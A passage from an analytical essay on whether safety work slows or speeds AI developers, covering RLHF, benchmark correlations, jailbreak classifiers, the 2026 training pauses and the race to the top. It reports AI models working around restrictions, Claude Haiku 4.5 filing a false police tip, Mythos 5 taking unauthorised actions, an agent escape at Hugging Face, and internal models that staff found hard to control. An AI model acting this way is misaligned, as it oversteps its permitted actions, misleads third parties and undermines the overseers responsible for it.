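The courts have since ruled differently on the two legal designations the government used. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one of them, finding that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. But MeriTalk reported that Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, but it had not decided by 20 November.

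Anthropic could win every remaining appeal and still not regain the Pentagon as a customer. The law may protect a developer from punishment for its views, but it can't make the government buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The Pentagon and the people who downloaded Claude that weekend wanted opposite things from an AI developer, so no policy on military use could have earned the trust of both. When buyers disagree like this, a safety policy wins a developer some customers and loses others to its rivals.

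### When a trusted company fails

Trust might also act as insurance. If customers and investors forgive a careful company more readily, its safety work protects revenue even when that work fails to prevent an accident. Research on other industries supports this in some circumstances and contradicts it in others.

In *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (2009), Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen studied how share prices reacted to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. Being known for activities that benefited society at large partly protected a company's share price, but treating customers and other trading partners well did not. The theory is that people who believe a company means well tend to blame its failures on bad luck or clumsiness rather than bad character.

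Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found the opposite effect in *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), a study of American car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with good reputations suffered a larger market penalty after recalls than those with poor reputations, because buyers expected more of them and were more surprised by defects.

The two results are compatible. Godfrey and colleagues studied investors and a general reputation for doing good, while Rhee and Haunschild studied buyers and a reputation for the same quality that had just failed. A developer known for work on catastrophic risk might therefore get some sympathy over a copyright lawsuit. It should expect much less if one of its models does something dangerous, because it told people to expect safety.

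Anthropic has had a mild test of this. On 9 October 2026 it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam and seems to have done no harm, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

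This failure is closer to the car recalls than to the lawsuits that Godfrey and colleagues studied, since monitoring a model is central to what Anthropic says it does well. Any penalty from buyers was too small to notice, and less than six weeks later investors paid $83 a share for the company. That is poor evidence that its reputation cushioned it, because the tip was trivial compared with everything else investors had to consider. A false tip that sent detectives after an innocent person could have drawn a very different reaction. The clearest setback came from Anthropic's own response. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it harder to test how its models behave on the real internet.

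## What safety work does to the product and the release schedule

The benefits described so far depend on how officials, rivals or customers react to safety work. In 2024, Anthropic argued that its safety research had helped AI science in general, a benefit that doesn't require any such reaction. If research meant to make a model safer also makes it more useful, the developer gains speed whether or not anyone trusts it. But safety work can use up computing power, block harmless requests and delay releases. "Faster" here means that one developer improves its own models sooner, except where a published technique helps the whole industry.

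### Training on human preferences

The best-known case of safety research improving a product dates from 2022. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of other story assignments.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tackled this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model,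 to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

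The two main training runs for the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was at that time a better investment than larger models, at least for the tasks their customers cared about. Nearly all of this work improved the product, so it would have been commercially worthwhile even if it had prevented no accidents.

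InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of the original next-word training back in, but did not remove them all.

It is debatable how much of the improvement was about safety. When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT was also no less biased. RLHF had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which also helps customers who want to misuse it.

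A company selling GPT-3 would have wanted that improvement anyway, so alignment researchers probably made it happen sooner rather than making it possible. OpenAI used much the same RLHF method for ChatGPT later in 2022, and rivals adopted it. RLHF therefore sped up the industry, but it no longer gives any one developer an advantage.

### When the alignment tax is negative

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as

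Δ = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

where Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. If the score rises, Δ is below zero, and the developer has a negative alignment tax.

Whether the tax is negative depends on the tests. InstructGPT's tax is negative if Φ measures which answers people prefer, and positive if Φ measures reading comprehension. The formula also omits staff time, computing power and delay. A technique can raise a model's scores and still delay its release by a month.

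Small models seem to lose more capability from alignment training than large ones do. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) reports that alignment training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of general knowledge and word prediction. It cites earlier work in which models with fewer than 10 billion parameters often got much worse after such training. Frontier models are far larger, so they may lose less.

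Newer methods aim for a tax close to zero. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that adds synthetic text to the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The method needs no new algorithm and appears to have only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to add and do little damage to capability. If so, the techniques already in use are a biased sample that makes safety look less burdensome than it is, because developers have passed over many that are harder to add or do more damage.

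### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

Some apparent cases of negative alignment tax may be ordinary capability progress labelled as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, then used principal component analysis to combine these results into one capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models' results.

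Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order was identical, zero means no relationship, and −100 per cent means the order was reversed. They set up every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
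|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
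| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks correlated more closely with general capability than one capability test usually does with another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability.

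A developer can raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model. If it reports the higher score as safety progress, it is safety-washing, perhaps unintentionally. Its safety and speed will seem to improve together, but only because TruthfulQA and capability benchmarks measure much the same thing. Computing power probably raises both scores, since TruthfulQA results correlated as closely with the amount of computing used in training as with capabilities. The correlation with capabilities therefore doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable.

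The negative correlations are worse for the claim. In this sample, more capable models more often told users what they wanted to hear, and they knew more that would help somebody build a weapon. Developers can't expect ordinary progress to solve these problems, so they have to fund separate work on them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and later training may have changed the figures, particularly for sycophancy. Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from capability, because a model that is good at biology will usually know some dangerous biology.

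### What safety classifiers cost

A developer can use classifiers to block the use of dangerous knowledge instead of removing it from the model. Anthropic has published how several generations of its own classifiers, aimed mostly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, affected refusals and computing needs. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version was much more practical. The research paper of the same name, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that it refused about 19 more of 5,000 sampled real conversations (0.38 per cent) and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer requests.

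Computers that could answer 100 requests without the classifiers could answer only 81 with them, which is a serious loss for a company short of chips. But the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company then cut the computing overhead to about 1 per cent. Its researchers first built a classifier that read each answer together with the request, because attackers had learned to make the two look harmless separately. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but required 50 per cent more computing. The researchers then added an initial check that sent only suspicious conversations to the classifier. The check needs almost no extra computing because it reads signals that the model already produces while it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++*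 reports a fortyfold reduction in overhead compared with using the classifier alone.

Refusals also fell, and over one month the new system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on every kind of question.

An average over all users can hide a much higher rate of wrongful refusals for a few. If 0.05 per cent of all queries were wrongly refused, and all of them came from a group that sends 1 per cent of the traffic, that group would lose one query in 20. Biologists may be in roughly this position. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's remark that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Hacking is probably even harder to filter without blocking harmless requests, because a programmer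 looking for a flaw to fix sends much the same request as someone looking for a flaw to exploit. That would explain why the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June blocked more harmless coding requests.

The classifiers show that safety research can greatly reduce the overhead of safety measures, as the weak version of the claim predicts. But they don't make a model more capable, and a rival that uses no classifiers still avoids the remaining 1 per cent. They let a developer move faster only compared with using the older classifiers or keeping the model off the market.

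Monitoring a developer's own research takes more computing. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead a substantial tax, even though it doesn't apply to all the computing the company uses to run models internally. OpenAI already uses the method that saved Anthropic so much computing, which is to start with simple checks and send suspicious cases to more powerful ones. But its monitors have to follow long sequences of actions by models that can use tools, which takes more work than checking a chat about chemistry.

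False alarms can stop research as well. When the system raises its most serious alert, OpenAI's safety, security and research staff have 30 minutes to establish that nothing is wrong. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed important work for safety reasons in 2026. *Anthropic verschiebt nächstes Modelltraining* (Cornelißen, 2026) distinguishes delays to a model's training, its release and its use inside the company. A late release, like a product withdrawal, mainly reduces sales, because the developer's researchers may still be able to use the model. Delays to training or internal use slow the research itself.

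| When | Developer | What it delayed | Effect on its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | Probably small |
| From July | OpenAI | Training by trial and error for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Slower |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models for several weeks | Slower |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its strongest models | Slower, by an unstated amount |
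| November to January 2027 or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Slower, though smaller projects continue |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Probably small |

Amodei said in October that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote in a reply to a critic. The reply listed nine such sacrifices as evidence of the company's sincerity.

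The lead he described was mostly in the market. Anthropic's researchers presumably had access to the models throughout, and there is no sign that the company's research slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI.

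METR's estimate doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos, but it shows why a late release is a poor measure of slower progress. Holding a model back can free computing power for research, since the developer doesn't need chips to serve it to customers. Over time, though, the lost revenue would reduce what the company can spend on chips. The four-month delay immediately held back customers who would have used Mythos to build their own AI, so it may have slowed the rest of the industry more than it slowed Anthropic.

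**OpenAI's pauses.** The training pause that followed the break-in at Hugging Face slowed research. OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment projects to the new environments first, so work on capabilities waited longer. Heath reported that the largest run stayed on hold while the company studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". The hold therefore concerned the models' behaviour as well as the security of the computers they ran on. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI later said it had interrupted training and testing of its strongest models in September for more safety work.

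In August Anthropic suggested that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, but about two weeks later it disclosed a pause of its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused new features. Each team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its previous work. Anthropic therefore lost much of the time it seemed to have gained on OpenAI through better safety work.

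On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said that no particular incident or concern had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety projects from the teams that train new models and run existing ones.

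Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The loss may be less than six weeks, since Anthropic expects smaller research projects to recover some of that time. It could also be more, because the staff who moved would otherwise have been improving models.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new advanced models. Cornelißen explains that the company was waiting for better classifiers against misuse, and that some launches had slipped as a result. This, too, delayed sales more than research.

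The company also bars its staff from using a new frontier model for work meant to make future models more capable during the first 14 days after training finishes. This restricts research directly, but only slightly. If a new model speeds up such work by a fifth, waiting 14 days to use it delays the work by a little over two days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 10 to 15 days. Andrew Yoon of the organisation CivAI considers both periods too short to prevent a drastic acceleration.

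Investors did not react badly to the announcement. In August, Heath had found it hard to imagine a listed company making a move like OpenAI's without a strong market reaction. Anthropic was listed by November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay. Other news may have moved the price, and one day's trading is weak evidence of whether investors would tolerate a year of delays.

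### Models that stay inside the company

The gap between the models AI developers build and the ones they release could widen. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

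If developers withheld a model from release but kept using it internally, customers would see progress slow down while research continued, perhaps at full speed. A company could truthfully say that it had held back a dangerous product while its researchers used it every day to build a stronger one. Withholding the model would not protect against an escape like the one that hit Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

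The employees' doubts also weaken the idea that developers can always release a model sooner by doing more safety work. More staff and computing power helped Anthropic build a classifier that takes little computing power to run, because the researchers knew what they wanted to block and could count the failures. Nobody has a comparable method for showing that a very capable model will stay under control. A developer that refuses to release such a model until it has one might wait for years.

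### Which safety work saves time

Safety work speeds up a developer most reliably when it fixes something customers already dislike. RLHF did this, and so can work to stop models from inventing facts or coding agents from deleting the wrong files. But every developer has a commercial reason to do this work, so a company known for caution shouldn't expect it to provide much of an advantage over rivals.

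Safeguards can also save time once a developer has decided to wait for them. Anthropic would not put Mythos-class models on general sale without stronger protection against hacking, so every week its safeguards team saved could have brought the release a week closer. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers built new secure environments that let paused research resume. People inside these companies may find the claim so persuasive because they see safety work end delays, though a developer that never promised to wait would not have had those delays.

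Protecting a model from theft can preserve a lead, but it doesn't make the next model arrive sooner, and the isolated computing clusters that Anthropic plans for its most sensitive models may well slow its researchers down. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and a thief who copied a frontier model could erase most of that lead almost immediately. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though Cornelißen notes that Amodei didn't say how serious they were.

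Monitoring, long evaluations, limits on internal use and postponed training save time only if they prevent a longer stoppage later. To break even, Anthropic's six-week postponement would need to lower the chance of a year-long stoppage by about 12 percentage points, or by about 6 if work on smaller projects recovers half the lost time. If the stoppages were as short as OpenAI's two-week pause, it would have to prevent three of them. Amodei wrote that developers need to slow down to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely, and did not justify the delay as a way to save time.

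## The race to the top and whether safety practices spread

Anthropic loses less ground from a postponement if its rivals postpone too. It hopes to press them to match its safety practices through a race to the top. That would ease the free-rider problem, since other developers would soon join one that started safety work alone. Once its rivals had matched its safeguards, that developer would stop losing ground to them, and the whole industry would have fewer accidents and stoppages. "Faster" in this argument mostly refers to the industry, though every company also cares about its own position.

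### How a practice is supposed to spread

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described several ways a safety practice can spread. A company publishes its technical methods, and others adopt them. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public and lawmakers oversee the industry. Customers and journalists sometimes ask other companies why they don't do the same.

Amodei gave the most detail about recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When one of these candidates accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he wrote, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company notices when it loses one. But it is only Amodei's account, and a company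 can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

In the example of five developers who stop together, a developer that begins safety work alone slows from a speed of 0.67 to 0.61, then rises to 0.77 when the other four join. It therefore needs about seven months of full cooperation to make up for each year alone. If the others take 17 months to follow, it needs ten months of cooperation to get back to where it would have been.

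The company that starts a race to the top does not easily recover its position among its rivals. They move at 0.70 of full speed while it does the safety work alone, and they keep the lead they gained after they join in. After 17 months they are ahead by about seven weeks of full-speed progress, and Amodei calls even a six-week delay substantial in this industry. The race to the top can speed up the industry and still leave the company that started it behind.

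### Safety frameworks since 2023

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023, promising to pause if a model became too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

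Meta published its framework just before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

Amodei has overstated how quickly this happened. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. Anthropic (2026) was more careful when it reviewed the policy's record in February. It named only OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and called their frameworks "broadly similar".

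The same review credits the RSP with changing Anthropic's own behaviour. The company developed its classifiers because its own rules required better protection against chemical and biological misuse, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers. The spread of classifiers is better evidence for the race to the top than the spread of frameworks, because a classifier blocks dangerous requests while a framework may only describe what a company intends to do.

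Rivals have been less willing to copy expensive restraint, though, than fairly cheap measures such as frameworks and classifiers. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the race started anyway. Anthropic's example could hardly have influenced OpenAI then, since few people outside the industry had heard of Anthropic or knew it was holding back a chatbot.

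### Imitation or shared pressure

Similar safety frameworks don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed their frameworks in parallel, under similar pressure from regulators, which makes the race-to-the-top theory harder to disprove than it looks.

The dates partly support this doubt. In the autumn of 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, and Meta published its own as the Paris deadline approached. Government deadlines explain this timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

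Both explanations can be partly right, because officials who want companies to publish safety policies need some idea of what a good one contains. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the rules under the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic's example may therefore have reached some rivals through governments. This could be the best route for the pace of the industry, since a law also binds companies that wouldn't change their practices to compete for recruits. But it would mean that competition did less to spread safety practices than Amodei thinks.

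The order in which companies followed Anthropic could help separate the explanations. If recruitment drives the spread, the companies that compete hardest with Anthropic for researchers should have followed soonest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow sooner than Meta, which fits. But they also had some of the most capable models, so governments were probably watching them most closely.

*Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. The timing of companies' safety frameworks supports that judgement. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, but the three companies that followed Anthropic took three, eight and 17 months to publish their own frameworks. Writing a framework is much easier than training a frontier model, so the comparison,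 if anything, understates how much more slowly safety practices spread.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that worries about falling behind can also weaken its promises. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, adding that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

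Anthropic already had an exception like this. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 RSP allowed the company to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor pushing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause came six months later. Rivals can copy a leader's exceptions as easily as its safeguards, though nobody has shown that OpenAI did so here.

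Anthropic released version 3 of its RSP on 24 February 2026, removing language that implied the company would pause alone if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is almost the reverse of the race to the top, because it assumes that rivals would ignore Anthropic's example when it mattered most.

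Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the commitment before any rival had forced it to. It had other reasons too. The old policy depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold, and in biology the company often couldn't tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

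Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. A strict promise can make a developer less honest about its models, which would also make it a worse example to follow.

Three promises in the current RSP depend on what other companies do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

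| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
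| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A delay under the first promise can use up Anthropic's lead but can't put the company behind. If leading developers are only a few months apart, the delay can't last more than a few months, however dangerous the model is. The second promise holds only if every competitor with a highly capable model is careful. The industry can gain time even if some companies aren't careful, since three careful companies were enough in the five-developer example.

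The third promise comes closest to a race to the top, and Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to copy it. It doesn't require every company to take part, so one good safeguard could spread from company to company. But it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could match at similar cost, and Anthropic doesn't have to slow down while it catches up.

Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. In the RSP, the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and Amodei presented the January postponement as a voluntary step. Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't carry out, and had doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also praised the regular Risk Reports introduced in version 3, in which the company explains why it has decided to go ahead with its models, including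 some it uses only internally. No other frontier developer published anything like them in a structured way.

They worried that many companies that had modelled their frameworks on the RSP might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They were also concerned that some people who had thought the pause commitment was binding no longer trusted Anthropic's promises. If recruits and rivals expect a company to drop a safety practice once it becomes burdensome, they have less reason to treat the practice as a standard.

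### Evaluators inside the companies

The most recent test of the race to the top began in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Earlier evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release.

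Rivals responded much faster than they had to the RSP. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four research organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI took about two months to let outsiders in, compared with about three to follow the RSP with a document.

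OpenAI adopted weaker measures than it had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A six-week review could find serious problems, but a permanent evaluator would be better placed to notice a company cutting corners after the review ends.

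It is also unclear why OpenAI acted. Both companies had promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI credited the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The break-in at Hugging Face gave every developer another reason to act. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

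Altman's pledge copied Anthropic's so closely and so soon that it is among the better evidence that rivals respond to Anthropic's example. The programme that followed looks more like OpenAI meeting the looser terms of the accord. Mowshowitz still welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, and he hoped the company would use it as a step towards the full commitment.

The practice was also inexpensive to copy. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The consulting firm Accenture, which will provide some of the evaluators, expects to invest the same amount. Anthropic's minimum share would be about 0.3 per cent of its operating expenses at the third-quarter rate.

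Evaluators who take a developer's money may not be able to hold it to a high standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so a rival can claim to match Anthropic while letting its evaluators see and report much less.

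METR began receiving employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its first study with that access examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

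That may well have been a good reason, but it shows a limit of the first route Amodei described, in which companies publish what they learn and others adopt it. Details of how a leading developer trains its models can help outsiders judge the danger, but they can also help rivals catch up. Anthropic may speed up the industry by publishing them, for reasons unrelated to preventing accidents, but other companies and the public have less to learn from if it doesn't.

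### Faults that customers don't notice

Competition is good at getting companies to fix faults that customers can see. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and users complained. Altman promised fixes, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When several companies' products have a fault like this, the first company to fix it can win customers from the others, so they all have a reason to hurry.

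Customers don't complain when a model lacks safeguards against biological weapons. Recruits and journalists can apply some of the pressure that customers don't, but they can't easily see how well a company monitors its internal models. The race to the top is therefore weakest for the hidden dangers that could cause the longest stoppages.

Even strong pressure doesn't ensure that every developer is careful enough. In the five-developer example, if four are careful and one isn't, the careless one causes nearly half of all accidents, and all five stop after each accident. An industry gains most from persuading its last careless developer to be careful, but that developer is also likely to care least about its reputation.

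A law can apply to such a company, and Anthropic doesn't claim that setting an example is enough on its own. Its current RSP says the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. The laws that grew out of the frameworks only partly achieve this, since they mainly require developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. In its February review, Anthropic admitted that safety had made little progress in federal policy.

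Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for this. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund made a milder criticism. They argued that if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic's own logic requires it to push harder for regulation.

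Amodei's November essay, which outlines a federal law, partly answers them, but the details will matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought an earlier draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Leading and speeding up

Amodei concedes that the race to the top involves what he calls a real tension. A leading company can do more to get others to adopt better safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. He believes that Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy.

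A company's safety goals can speed up AI development even if its safety work does not. The company may train stronger models because it believes it must lead the industry for its safety practices to spread. If its rivals respond by training stronger models of their own, everyone moves faster. This extra speed comes from competition, and would appear even if the safety practices prevented no accidents.

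Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a research infrastructure team there, thinks this is roughly what happened. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; dated 26 November, updated 1 December) describes how Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually the company came to see it as desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

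Each step made sense to people who believed that Anthropic would do more good than its competitors. But the same belief made it easier to justify compromises on safety, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant the company was to accept any risk of falling behind. The letter says that Anthropic accelerated the race significantly because it advanced the frontier, it pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and its models helped Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

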